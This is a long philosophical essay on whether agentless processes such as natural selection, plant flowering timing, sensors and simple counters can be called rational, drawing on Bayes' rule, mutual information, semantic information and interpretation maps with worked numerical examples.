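# Criteria for Rationality in Evolution, Learned Mechanisms and Other Processes Without an Agent

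## What does it mean to call a process rational?

In most everyday and philosophical use, rationality is a quality of thinkers. A person is rational when her beliefs rest on good reasons and her choices make sense given those beliefs and her aims. Some writers apply the word more widely, to any causal process whose internal patterns come to match the world by more than luck, whether or not anyone in the process reasons. In this sense, natural selection, a market, a habit or a trained neural network can be rational. The proposal is partly about how to use a word, but it rests on the substantive claim that whatever makes good reasoning good can also be present where nobody is reasoning.

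In October, a gardener notices that the nights are getting longer. The forecast low is two degrees, and she lost her dahlias in the same week last year. She concludes that winter is close and digs up the tubers. If a neighbour asks why, she can give her reasons.

Purple loosestrife, a perennial herb of Swedish shores and wetlands, also has to time its growth and flowering around the winter. A plant that flowers late has little time left to make seed, while one that flowers early gives up growth that would have let it make more. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants*, analysed an experiment that raised plants from fifteen Swedish populations in one garden at Umeå. The growing season at the plants' places of origin lasts between 135 and 205 days on average. In the shared garden, the populations' average dates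 of first flowering still ranged from 5 to 27 July, and plants from places with longer seasons tended to flower later. All the plants had the same weather, so the difference between populations is inherited.

The average flowering dates of the loosestrife plants are also close to a theoretical optimum, though the plants don't calculate it. In the model that Park and colleagues adapted, the best day to start flowering, counted from the beginning of spring, is T − 1/f, where T is the length of the season in days and f is the plant's maximum relative growth rate per day. For a season of 144 days, their fitted growth rate is about 0.0105, which puts the best date at 144 − 95, or day 49. For a season of 205 days, the same calculation with that season's fitted growth rate gives about day 70. The observed averages ranged from day 50 to day 71. The match is less impressive than it looks, because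 Park and colleagues estimated the growth rates from the flowering dates instead of measuring them separately.

The loosestrife figures compare populations, and nobody observed the dates changing. *Rapid adaptation and extinction across climates in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments* (Wu, Bellagio and colleagues, 2025) reports change observed as it happened. The researchers sowed the same mixture of 231 lines of thale cress, a small annual, in gardens across Europe, the Levant and North America, with twelve trays in each garden. In 24 of the 30 gardens that yielded data, the same gene variants tended to become more or less common across the garden's trays. Chance alone would have changed the trays in different ways. Some of the variants that showed signs of adaptation to climate were connected with the timing of spring flowering.

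The gardener and the plant lineage both end up with something that suits the winter, and in both cases this isn't luck. Do they share something that deserves to be called rationality, or are they alike only in their results?

### Reasons, consistency and fitness

The answer depends on what "rational" means, and usage does little to settle that. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, describes rationality as one of the most central but least well-defined concepts in cognitive science. In 2006, the biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three uses of the word, each common in different disciplines, and this distinction resolves much of the confusion.

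Philosophers and psychologists mostly use "rational" to mean believing or acting on appropriate reasons (reason-based rationality, or Kacelnik's PP-rationality). Whether a belief or action is rational depends on how it came about, so a lucky guess is not rational even when it is right. Economists tend to mean that choices fit together as if the chooser were maximising one quantity (consistency-based rationality, or E-rationality). For example, someone who takes tea over coffee and coffee over water should take tea over water. The quantity can be anything, and the chooser's thought process does not matter. Biologists mean behaviour that maximises inclusive fitness in the relevant circumstances (fitness-based rationality, or B-rationality). Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

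These three uses of "rational" classify stones, stomachs and institutions differently. A stone has no reasons and no offspring, so it doesn't qualify under two of them. The third, consistency, doesn't exclude it so easily, because a stone on a slope always rolls down, and an observer could describe it as consistently minimising its potential energy. Excluding it requires limiting the criterion to real choices and then defining a real choice.

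A stomach has no reasons for what it does, but it releases acid when food arrives, and an animal whose stomach did this badly would have fewer offspring. A biologist can therefore ask whether the stomach's responses are the best available for the animal's fitness. A central bank publishes and debates its reasons, but it has no genes or offspring, so inclusive fitness has no obvious application to it. An institution may also have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. If three committee members rank three policies in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Conversely, Chater raises the possibility that some rationality belongs primarily to groups and emerges as many people argue, bargain and correct one another over time.

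The three uses disagree even about ordinary animals. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two co-authors with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. They are not sufficient because an animal that always preferred the smaller of two meals would be consistent but would starve. To see why they are not necessary, suppose a bird does best to take a safe food source when its reserves are high and a risky one when they are low. An observer who records the choices but not the reserves may see the bird prefer safe to risky on Monday and risky to safe on Tuesday, so its choices will appear inconsistent even though both are adaptive.

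None of the three kinds of rationality quite matches the proposed wider use of "rational". Fitness-based rationality comes closest, but it applies to the loosestrife plant's behaviour of flowering at a good time, while the wider use applies to the process that produced this timing.

### Irrational and arational

A stone is *arational*, which means that standards of rationality do not apply to it, whereas something irrational is subject to those standards and fails them. The philosopher Giovanni Rolla, in *Reconceiving Rationality*, explains the contrast through the different things people call rational. When they call a person rational in the broadest sense, they mean that it is fair to hold her to standards of reasoning. On a common view, normal adults qualify, while small children and other animals do not. When they call one of her beliefs irrational, they assume that the standards apply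 to her and mean that the belief falls short of them, so only a creature that is rational in this broad sense can have an irrational belief. People also call actions rational, and Rolla argues that they often mean only that the action was an efficient way to a goal, regardless of what reasoning, if any, preceded it.

Rolla uses this last point to argue that an organism acts rationally insofar as it keeps up a proficient interaction with its environment, which it can do without having reasons. But he also holds that only something an organism *does* can be rational, so rationality implies agency. The plant lineage is not an organism and performs no acts, so on his account it is arational, however well its flowering dates fit.

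The proposal extends rationality further than Rolla does, so it must also allow that a lineage can do badly. Otherwise, calling a lineage rational is only a compliment. Ragweed, an invasive annual, may show what doing badly looks like. According to *Phenological Variation in Ambrosia artemisiifolia L. Facilitates Near Future Establishment*, the species reportedly needs nights of at least eight hours before it will flower, and Stockholm has none that long until mid-August. The earliest flowering that observers reported in Sweden between 2004 and 2013 was on 21 August, apparently too late for the plant to ripen seed before frost kills it.

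Ragweed has fared better elsewhere in Europe. *Large haploblocks underlie rapid adaptation in the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* includes a survey of 985 pressed specimens, the oldest from 1830. Among plants from the north, recent specimens are more likely to be in flower than old ones. The specimens alone cannot show whether this change is inherited or due to a run of warm years, but garden experiments also indicate that northern populations have evolved earlier flowering. It therefore seems fairer to call the flowering date of Swedish ragweed a failure than to call selection one, because selection has had little chance to correct the date there.

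### Keeping reliability and dropping reasons

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick identified two themes in the philosophical literature, that "rationality is a matter of reasons" and that "rationality is a matter of reliability" (quoted in Rolla). Reasons for a belief are reasons to think that it is true or has some other merit, such as explanatory power. The procedure behind a belief is reliable if it leads to a high percentage of true beliefs.

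A careful person usually has both good reasons and reliability. The gardener's reasons are good partly because conclusions drawn from forecasts and past frosts tend to be right. The loosestrife lineage has something like reliability but no reasons. The proposal requires reliability for rationality, but not reasons.

According to the *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick held that a belief without reasons may be reliable but is not rational. For a belief to be rational, the use of reasons must be what makes it reliable. On this view, even a person's true belief that she is seeing blue hardly counts as rational, because she did not reach it by weighing reasons. Whether he was right to require reasons is disputed.

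"What Is Justified Belief?" (Alvin Goldman, 1979) offers a precedent for evaluating a process without requiring anyone to have reasons for its results, though it concerns justified belief and not rationality as such. Goldman argued that a belief is justified by the processes or properties that make it so, and he did not assume that the believer has any argument or reason for it. He also wanted to account for justification without relying on words like "reasonable", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains. His account still requires a believer, though one may wonder how much the believer contributes if the process provides the justification. In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dropped the believer and called a physical process rational if one can view it as an imperfect approximation of Bayes' rule.

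### Bayes' rule and mutual information

A *process* is a chain of causes and effects with inputs, changing internal states and outputs, whether or not anyone directs it. In the plant lineage, the inputs include the seasons, the internal state is the mix of gene variants in the population, and the outputs are plants that flower on certain days. An *agent* is a system that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. The gardener is an agent, and many processes happen inside her.

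*Bayes' rule* states how much a piece of evidence should change the probabilities of rival hypotheses. The new probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to one. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

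Suppose the gardener buys a frost sensor that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is frost. On a given night, frost and no frost are equally likely, so each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. Tonight the sensor reads "frost". The probability of this reading is 0.8 if there is frost and 0.2 if there isn't. Multiplying each by the prior gives 0.4 for frost and 0.1 for no frost. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.5, gives a posterior probability (the probability after the evidence) of 0.8 for frost and 0.2 for no frost.

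For the mutual information, compare the uncertainty before and after the reading. The standard measure is entropy, which for two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Before the reading, p is 0.5 and H is 1 bit. After either reading, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and H is about 0.72 bits. The difference, about 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between sensor and weather. It is this small, even though the sensor is right four times in five, because a coin toss would be right half the time without carrying any information about the weather.

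Mutual information measures how much information the sensor's readings carry about frost, whether or not anything uses them well, while Bayes' rule specifies how to use them. If the sensor is wired backwards, so that it is right only 20% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.28 bits, because anyone who knows about the wiring can reverse each reading. In early September, when frost has a prior probability of only 0.1, a reading of "frost" from the original sensor gives products of 0.08 and 0.18, and a posterior of about 0.31. A device that covered the dahlias at every reading of "frost" would behave the same way in both months, whereas a process that followed Bayes' rule would arrive at 0.8 in one and 0.31 in the other.

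### A result, a type of process and an agent

Whether a single result is correct, whether a type of process is any good, and whether the agent who runs it is behaving sensibly are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Suppose a frost sensor reads "frost" one night and the morning is mild. The reading was false, but the sensor is no worse than it was the day before, and the gardener who covered her plants did nothing foolish. If the sensor jams and reads "frost" every night, its readings in a cold week in January are all true, but it is worthless. A gardener with an excellent sensor may still behave foolishly, for example by ignoring it because she dislikes the colour of the box.

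*Reliability* is the share of true results that a type of process yields in a stated range of conditions, so it is a property of the type and not of a single reading. The figure depends on the range. Suppose the 80% sensor is right 95% of the time on dry nights and 65% on foggy ones, with both kinds of night equally common. A reading taken on a foggy night belongs both to a type that is right 80% of the time and to one that is right 65% of the time. It also belongs to countless other types, such as readings taken on that day of the week. Philosophers call the question of which type to use the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution. In practice, one can only state which type and conditions one has chosen.

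We can assess the gardener's conclusion about the winter, her way of reaching it, and the gardener herself. The loosestrife has a flowering date and a process of selection behind it, but no one runs that process. Anyone who calls the lineage rational must therefore be assessing a type of process, and should make clear which one. One description can easily cover two processes, as the thale cress from Wu and colleagues' gardens shows. A single plant registers winter when cold represses one of its genes, *FLC*, which otherwise holds back flowering. *Natural variation in autumn expression is the major adaptive determinant* traces how inherited versions of that gene, which differ mainly in how active they are in autumn, have enabled plants to adapt to different climates. "The plant responds to winter" can therefore mean that one plant's gene activity changed over a few cold months or that a population's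 stock of gene variants changed over many generations, and either process could work well while the other worked badly.

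## When does a physical process track reality?

A process *tracks* an aspect of the world if that aspect causes the process's state to match it, so that the state would have been different had the world been different. The gardener's jammed sensor matches the weather on cold nights but doesn't track it. The proposal to call processes rational requires a test that separates tracking from luck without appealing to anyone's reasons. Yudkowsky offered one in a September 2002 message to an online mailing list.

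### Yudkowsky's definition

On one account, a physical process that approximates Bayes' rule must encounter a variable with some regularity and undergo a lasting change that depends on the variable's value. The change must sometimes enable later achievements, and it must do so because of regularities in the world, either within the variable itself or between it and other variables.

A thale cress plant in winter fits this description. The variable is temperature, and the lasting change is that *FLC* stays repressed after the cold ends, which lets the plant flower in spring. This works because a growing season usually follows a long cold spell, which is a regularity between variables. If cold spells came at random times of year, the same change would be useless. A regularity within a single variable can also make a lasting change useful. An animal that returns to yesterday's feeding place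 relies on food tending to stay where it was.

Yudkowsky used "achievement", an awkward word for something without aims, to mean nonaccidental development towards a goal state that recurs across several classes of physical system. Reproduction qualifies, and he saw nothing comparable in the dynamics of stars. If recurrence were enough, roundness would qualify too, since planets, stars and raindrops all tend towards it. But he added that the goal of reproduction accounts for much of the complexity of organisms, and roundness accounts for no comparable complexity.

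### Why luck doesn't count

The word "nonaccidental" had already mattered a lot in an argument on the same list a few weeks earlier. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002), in *Metarationality*, objected that Yudkowsky was using "rational" to mean "anything that works". In that sense, a bird that mates purely on instinct is acting rationally, because mating serves its goal of reproducing. Goertzel preferred a narrower sense, in which a rational process takes place in a mind that represents premises and conclusions and gets from one to the other by logical inference. He guessed that separating the two senses would resolve about 75% of the disagreement.

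In *Metarationality*, Yudkowsky (2002) repeated a challenge to name any nonaccidental success, and said he would show that rationality lies beneath it. Goertzel had suggested the melody of the "Ode to Joy". Yudkowsky accepted that Beethoven might have found parts of it by luck, but he thought it was no accident that people still know the melody, because music that reliably moves listeners is more likely to become famous.

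Goertzel had also asked whether his persistence would count as part of his rationality if it led him to succeed. Yudkowsky said it would if Goertzel had chosen to persist because he had noticed that persistence tends to succeed, or if evolution had favoured persistence because of some regularity that covered both the ancestral cases and the present one. The second case shows most clearly what "nonaccidental" means here. The regularity that gave the process its trait must also explain why the trait succeeds now.

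Suppose a meadow plant flowers early because its ancestors evolved to escape summer drought, and it also happens to set seed before the council mows the verge in July. The plant's escape from drought is nonaccidental, but it escapes the mower by luck, at least until mowing has removed the late-flowering plants for some generations. Escaping by luck gives no reason to expect the plant to escape again if the council changes its mower or mowing dates.

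This partly answers Goertzel. A lottery ticket can work without being rational, and a key opens a lock without changing in any lasting way. However, Yudkowsky attributed rationality to the complete causal history of a process, and a key's history includes a locksmith. If that history counts, almost everything that works other than by accident would again qualify as rational.

The claim also risks being circular. In a remark that Goertzel quoted, Yudkowsky said that such processes "work because they are rational and are rational because they work". If "rational" just meant "nonaccidentally successful", it would be true by definition that rationality underlies every nonaccidental success. The claim needs an independent reason to think success requires anything like Bayes' rule.

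### The argument from the second law

Yudkowsky gave such a reason in 2008, in the essay *Searching for Bayes-Structure*. Anyone who finds a machine turning a wheel with no visible source of power will look for a hidden battery, because the alternative is a violation of the laws of physics. Yudkowsky thought that a mind that arrives at true beliefs should prompt a similar search. His argument has five steps:

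1. At first, the mind has no mutual information with some part of its environment.
2. Later, it has 10 bits, which is enough to single out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities.
3. Mutual information cannot come from nothing. That would violate the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, except with negligible probability.
4. So the mind must have encountered evidence in between.
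5. It must also have processed some of that evidence in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes, however inefficiently.

The conclusion doesn't require the mind to calculate probabilities or get them right. It would apply to any mind that forms true beliefs, and Yudkowsky extended it to every useful part of such a mind, even a part that looks Bayesian only in the context of what surrounds it.

### One match proves nothing

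Mutual information is a property of a range of possible cases, not of a single case. Suppose a ball is in one of 1,024 boxes and someone blindly guesses the right one. Her guess looks like knowledge, but the mutual information between her guesses and the ball's position is zero, because she would have made the same guess wherever the ball was. The way to find out whether she has any information is to move the ball and ask her again. Three correct answers in a row would happen by chance only about once in a billion tries.

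Physicists who study memory use a similar criterion. According to *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (2013), something is a memory only if it could have recorded more than one thing. A stopped clock fails this test even when it shows the correct time, because it would show the same time at any other hour.

The statement "this belief carries 10 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which alternatives were possible and how likely each was, just as a reliability figure is incomplete without its conditions.

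### What the second law rules out

The third step is partly true, because creating mutual information can require releasing heat. Suppose a mind and a part of its environment are independent, so the entropy of the pair is the sum of their separate entropies. If they come to share 10 bits while their separate entropies stay the same, the entropy of the pair falls by 10 bits. Lowering entropy by n bits releases at least n × kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings.

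In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) put the minimum work needed to acquire information at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. They compare this with the energy a system can lose by lacking one bit. In their example, a hamburger containing a million joules of energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Without the bit that specifies the location, the system misses the hamburger half the time and so forgoes 500,000 joules on average.

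We can learn little about the mind from the energy needed to correlate it with its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that the environment may supply this energy, or an outside agent who sets up the situation. Sometimes none is needed. When two systems interact, their individual entropies may rise, and then they can become correlated without any fall in their joint entropy. Such correlations generally build up whenever physical systems come into contact.

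The fourth step still holds, and it doesn't need the second law. Probability theory alone implies that two initially independent systems will stay independent unless they interact, directly or through something else. So the mind must have been in contact with the thing it has information about, or with something connected to it. This doesn't show that the mind inferred anything from that contact.

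### Records without inference

Footprints on a beach carry information about who walked there. *Mixing, tunnelling and the direction of time* (2020) uses them to explain why we remember the past and not the future. Wind and waves erase footprints but almost never make them, so a footprint is evidence that someone has passed, not that someone will. The sand has gained information, though nobody would say it has inferred anything. Similarly, a tree ring tends to be wide after a good growing season and narrow after a dry one, and a trunk with two hundred rings can easily carry more than 10 bits of information about past summers.

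In earlier work, Wolpert distinguished computer-type memories from photograph-type memories. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) explains that the photograph type needs less computation, but something must first put it into a suitable starting state. The tide does this when it smooths the sand on a beach. After that, recording requires only contact and a surface that keeps the mark. None of this involves weighing rival hypotheses or combining new evidence with a prior probability.

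A mind can acquire information the way a record does, without inferring it. A pupil who copies ten true-or-false answers from a well-prepared neighbour gains up to 10 bits about the answer key, although the neighbour did all the inferring. Unless the neighbour counts as part of the process, this case undermines the fifth step even if Yudkowsky's argument is only about minds and a tree ring is useless until a climatologist reads it.

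Yudkowsky's 2002 definition handles records better than his later argument does. The tree meets the first two conditions because it encounters a variable and undergoes a lasting change that depends on the variable's value. But the definition also requires the change to enable some later achievement, and the width of a ring from 1890 probably does nothing for the tree today.

### Information and accuracy

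The frost sensor that is wired backwards carries as much information as the original, but it shows a different problem with the fifth step. Suppose that frost and no frost are equally likely, and that each sensor in turn controls a device that covers the dahlias whenever the sensor reads "frost". The device does the right thing on 80% of nights with the original sensor, but on only 20% with the reversed one. A coin toss would be right on 50% of nights, so the device does worse with the reversed sensor's information than it would with none.

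A mind could become more confident that there would be no frost whenever the evidence favoured frost. It could go from zero bits to ten in this way while moving against Bayes' rule every time, and its beliefs would then be mostly false. So the fifth step does not follow from the other four.

It does follow if one adds that the mind's beliefs are true more often than chance would make them, and Yudkowsky's essay does start from a mind that arrives at *true* beliefs. Let a be the probability that the mind believes "frost" when there is frost, and b the probability that it believes "frost" when there isn't. If frost and no frost are equally likely, the share of true beliefs is

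(a + 1 − b) / 2,

which is more than half exactly when a is greater than b. Bayes' rule tells an observer who learns that the mind believes "frost" to raise her probability of frost, again exactly when a is greater than b. In this simple case, being right more often than chance and leaning the way Bayes' rule prescribes are the same fact under two descriptions.

The repaired argument is therefore sound but proves less than it seems to. It establishes the direction in which the mind's beliefs lean, but not how they came to lean that way or whether they changed by roughly the right amount. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, writing that knowing *that* some form of cognition is Bayesian, without knowing how, gives only "a hint at the form an answer would take".

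Accuracy alone isn't enough either. In early September, when frost comes on one night in ten, a device that always reads "no frost" is right 90% of the time, more often than the 80% sensor, but its readings carry no information about which nights have frost.

### Adding use to the criterion

The tree ring makes no use of the information it carries, and the reversed sensor makes harmful use of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure use without assuming that anyone has reasons. They call any statistical correlation between a system and its environment *syntactic information*. *Semantic information* is the part that the system needs to keep existing. They measure how well a system maintains its existence with a *viability function*, for which they mostly use negative entropy. A system scores high if it keeps itself in a small set of orderly states and low if it has fallen apart.

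One test of whether a physical process tracks reality is to scramble the correlation between its state and its surroundings, then check whether it persists less well. Suppose many birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If each bird is moved to a random forest with its memories intact, those memories no longer correspond to any hidden food, and more of the birds will die within the year. Rocks swapped between fields last as long as before. Hurricanes swapped between similarly warm seas are also about as strong an hour later, although a hurricane, unlike a rock, depends on a constant flow of energy.

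Kolchinsky and Wolpert also quantify the information held by a simple simulated agent. The agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. Its exact information about the food's location amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent moves towards the food at each step and eats as soon as the food is within one location. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a disordered state that represents death.

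If the agent's information is completely scrambled, it heads for a random location. It still eats if the food is in one of the middle three locations, because those are within reach from the start. But if the food is at one end, the agent gets close enough only when its random target is one of the two locations on that side, so it misses the food in 6 of 25 cases. After five steps, the scrambled agent's entropy is about 22 bits higher than the original's.

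Partial scrambling shows which bits matter. The agent loses nothing if it can no longer distinguish the middle three locations, so it only needs to distinguish "far left", "middle" and "far right", which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The entropy of that distribution, about 1.37 bits, is the agent's semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits are accurate but don't help the agent.

Later work found the same pattern in a more realistic model. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) describes a simulated forager that finds resources with a sensor. Some of the correlation between the forager and its environment could be lost without affecting the forager's survival. Beyond that point, survival fell steadily as sensor noise increased, according to the review *The Physics of Life* (2025).

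The scrambling test can also detect the reversed sensor. In a variant of the simulation, the agent moves away from the food. Scrambling its information then improves its viability, so the information has negative value. The amount of semantic information can't be negative, however, because it includes every bit that affects survival, for better or worse. A criterion for rational processes therefore has to use the value of the information and not just the amount.

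### Survival and other standards

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a standard that belongs to the system itself, unlike a goal that an observer assigns to it. They only partly succeed, because the scientist still chooses the viability function, the boundary between system and environment, the time period and the range of starting conditions. They reply that a viability function, unlike most goals, makes sense for any physical system, and that achieving almost any goal requires staying in existence. This is reasonable, but negative entropy is a crude measure of staying in existence because, as they note, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

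The larger difficulty is that information can be accurate without helping a system survive. In another of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples, a system has one bit about the location of its food and a thousand bits about things that make no difference to it. On their account, all thousand are meaningless, and so is an astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy unless it helps her survive. It seems better to keep their method of scrambling a correlation, but to check whether the process does worse at *any* stated result, such as predicting next week's observations. The drawback is that somebody has to state the result, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert hoped to avoid.

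The test also has to account for how the system got its information. The simulated agent never found out where the food was, because the modellers built the location into its starting state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this *stored* semantic information and distinguish it from the *observed* kind, which a system acquires over time. Some bacteria, for example, repeatedly sense the direction of food and swim towards it. To measure observed information, one leaves the starting state alone and scrambles the environment's influence on the system at each later step. This comes close to Yudkowsky's requirement that the process encounter the variable.

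### Is accumulating evidence already a little rational?

In an online discussion of thermostats and other control systems, one participant claimed that evolution by natural selection accumulates evidence without any rationality. Another disagreed, because he defined rationality as using evidence to improve behaviour on average. Natural selection does this very crudely, since it responds only to reproductive success and shifts gene frequencies in the right direction by much less than the best amount, but he still considered this small improvement rational at a very low level. The first participant used the word only for actions planned to constrain the future. They agreed that they were describing the same events and disagreed only about the word.

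The tree ring example suggests that both participants were partly right. A tree accumulates evidence about the weather for two centuries without becoming even slightly rational about it, so accumulating evidence is not a low degree of rationality. But the second participant was defending a stronger criterion, improvement in response to evidence, which a tree ring doesn't meet.

### The conditions that remain

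A process tracks an aspect of the world in the sense that the proposal needs if it meets four conditions:

1. Over a stated range of cases, the state of the process varies with that aspect, so that the two share mutual information.
2. The state varies because the process encountered that aspect or something connected with it, and the change outlasts the encounter.
3. The process does better at a stated result with this correlation intact than with the correlation scrambled.
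4. The improvement comes from a regularity that covers both the cases that shaped the process and the cases in which one is judging it.

None of the conditions requires a change of the size that Bayes' rule prescribes. Blind guesses and stopped clocks fail the first condition. A simple thermostat fails the second, because its metal strip bends with the current room temperature and keeps no trace of yesterday's. Tree rings and reversed sensors fail the third. Thale cress meets all the conditions. If an experimenter chilled the plants at random times of year, many would flower in the wrong season and leave fewer seeds.

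## Can any physical system be described as reasoning?

Yudkowsky claimed in an essay to find Bayesian structure beneath every process that arrives at true beliefs. One reader replied that this reveals nothing about the processes, because anyone can express anything in Bayesian terms. Anyone can also express anything in the programming language C, the reader argued, but that doesn't make the universe a program.

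Suppose someone records a stone's temperature every minute as it warms in the morning sun. They also work out what a perfect Bayesian would believe about that night's frost as new forecasts come in over the same morning, and write a table that pairs the stone's temperature at each minute with the Bayesian's belief at that minute. Using this table, we can describe the stone as reasoning perfectly all morning. But the person who wrote the table did the reasoning, and the stone contributed only a series of distinct temperatures to use as labels.

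The table also works only for that one morning. If the 9.01 forecast had been mild, the Bayesian would have changed her mind, but the stone would have kept warming as before, so the table would have given the wrong belief. Matching one recorded history is as weak a test as one lucky guess about a ball in a box. A better test would fix the translation in advance and require it to hold for every input the system could receive.

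### Interpretation maps and the consistency equation

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, express this requirement as an equation. They start with a *machine*, which is anything that has internal states, receives inputs and moves from state to state by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. To interpret the machine as reasoning, an observer must add an *interpretation map* and a *model*. The interpretation map assigns each state a belief, which is a probability for each hypothesis about something hidden from the machine. The model gives the probability of each input if a particular hypothesis is true. The frost sensor's error rates were a model of this kind.

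Let b(x | y) be the probability that the map assigns to hypothesis x when the machine is in state y, and let m(s | x) be the model's probability of input s if x is true. Suppose that input s can take the machine from state y to state y′. The interpretation is consistent if, for every hypothesis and every such move,

b(x | y) × m(s | x) = P(s | y) × b(x | y′).

Here P(s | y) is the overall probability of the input, the sum of b(x | y) × m(s | x) over all hypotheses. In words, the prior probability of a hypothesis times the probability of the input if that hypothesis is true must equal the overall probability of the input times the new probability of the hypothesis.

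Dividing both sides by P(s | y) gives Bayes' rule. Here the new probability is whatever the map assigns to the machine's new state, and nobody calculates it. An observer must arrive at the same belief whether they translate the machine's new state into a belief or translate its old state and then apply Bayes' rule.

If the interpretation gives an input zero probability, the machine can respond to it in any way and still satisfy the equation, because Bayes' rule doesn't define an update for such inputs. The equation also assumes that the hidden thing doesn't change. Virgo and colleagues give a more general version in which it can change and the model includes how it does so.

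Once the observer has committed to a map and a model, one can test whether the machine passes by measuring how it responds to its inputs. The description can therefore turn out to be false, which is the main answer to the charge that anything can be called Bayesian.

### A counter of coin tosses

One example from Virgo and colleagues is a machine that counts how often each of two inputs has occurred. Suppose it counts tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown. The hypotheses are all the values of p between 0 and 1, and in the model, each toss comes up heads with probability p.

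When the counter reads h heads and t tails, the map assigns it the belief Beta(1 + h, 1 + t), a curve over the possible values of p with height proportional to pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ. Before any tosses, the curve is flat, so no value is more likely than another. The expected chance of heads is (1 + h) / (2 + h + t). After 7 heads and 3 tails, it is 8/12, or about 0.67, which is a little closer to one half than the observed share of 0.7.

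To check the equation, suppose that the next toss is heads. With the scaling that makes the total probability one, the belief after 7 heads and 3 tails is 1320 p⁷(1 − p)³. Multiplying it by p, the model's probability of heads, gives the left side of the equation:

1320 p⁸(1 − p)³.

The counter moves to 8 heads and 3 tails, for which the map gives the belief 1980 p⁸(1 − p)³. The overall probability of heads was 8/12, so the right side is

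8/12 × 1980 p⁸(1 − p)³ = 1320 p⁸(1 − p)³.

The two sides agree for every value of p. They also agree for tails and every other reading, so the counter passes even though it only adds one to a number.

Another counter has an internal switch that makes it skip every second toss. If it reads 7 heads and 3 tails and the next toss is a head that it skips, the left side of the equation is still 1320 p⁸(1 − p)³. But the reading hasn't changed, so the right side is 8/12 × 1320 p⁷(1 − p)³, or 880 p⁷(1 − p)³. The two sides differ for almost every value of p, so this counter fails under the same map and model.

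The counter that ignores every second toss still produces an estimate that approaches the coin's true chance of heads in the long run, though it needs twice as many tosses. A counter that ignored only every second tail would be much worse, because its estimate for a fair coin would approach 2/3. Both counters fail the test, which doesn't measure how much harm a departure from Bayes' rule does.

### Changing the model

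The counter that ignores every second toss can pass if the observer changes the model. She could assume that those tosses are of a different coin, which reveals nothing about the one she is interested in. Under Bayes' rule, they would then have no weight, so the counter would be consistent in ignoring them.

This doesn't work for a counter that drops tosses at random. A head might change the counter's reading or leave it unchanged, but the equation requires the same new belief in both cases because the input was the same. So if the interpretation treats heads and tails as possible in every state, it has to assign the same belief to every state. Virgo and colleagues prove a similar result for any machine with finitely many states that can move from any state to any other on any input. The test is therefore very strict, since most real devices are noisy. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar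 equations exist for approximate reasoning, which would be more useful for real devices, but they don't provide one.

The test is also so lenient that a stone can pass it. We can assign the same belief to all the stone's states and model its inputs as equally likely whichever hypothesis is true. Under Bayes' rule, these inputs should leave the belief unchanged, and the belief does stay the same. Every machine has a *trivial interpretation* of this kind. The charge against Yudkowsky is therefore literally correct, because any physical system can be described as Bayesian. But a trivial interpretation attributes no learning to the stone. If we instead model the forecasts as evidence about frost, the stone fails the test at the first informative forecast.

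Excluding trivial interpretations still leaves more than one. Suppose an observer thinks that a coin lands either heads 75% of the time or tails 75% of the time, and at first considers the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the odds are 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, and the probability that the next toss is heads is 61/82, or about 0.74. The ordinary counter also passes under this interpretation. The same machine in the same state can therefore be read as expecting heads with probability 0.67 or 0.74.

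Nothing in the counter's workings favours one of these numbers. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or evolutionary selection for a particular interpretation, could do so. Evolutionary selection fits well with the earlier requirement that a match be nonaccidental. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, that a system's own dynamics must determine how its beliefs are described. The coin counter doesn't meet this standard, and it is hard to see how any machine with several consistent interpretations could meet it without some further way to choose between them.

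### Consistent but wrong

Virgo and colleagues deliberately left the real source of the inputs out of the consistency equation, because a reasoner can have consistent beliefs that are wrong, or reason well in one environment and then end up in another.

Suppose the counter's inputs come from a device that alternates between heads and tails. After 1,000 inputs, the counter reads 500 of each. Under the original interpretation, these counts represent about 95% confidence that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.47 and 0.53, and a probability of one half that the next toss is heads. Yet each input can be predicted with certainty from the one before. Every update follows Bayes' rule, but the model treats the tosses as independent, so the counter will never learn the pattern, however many inputs it receives.

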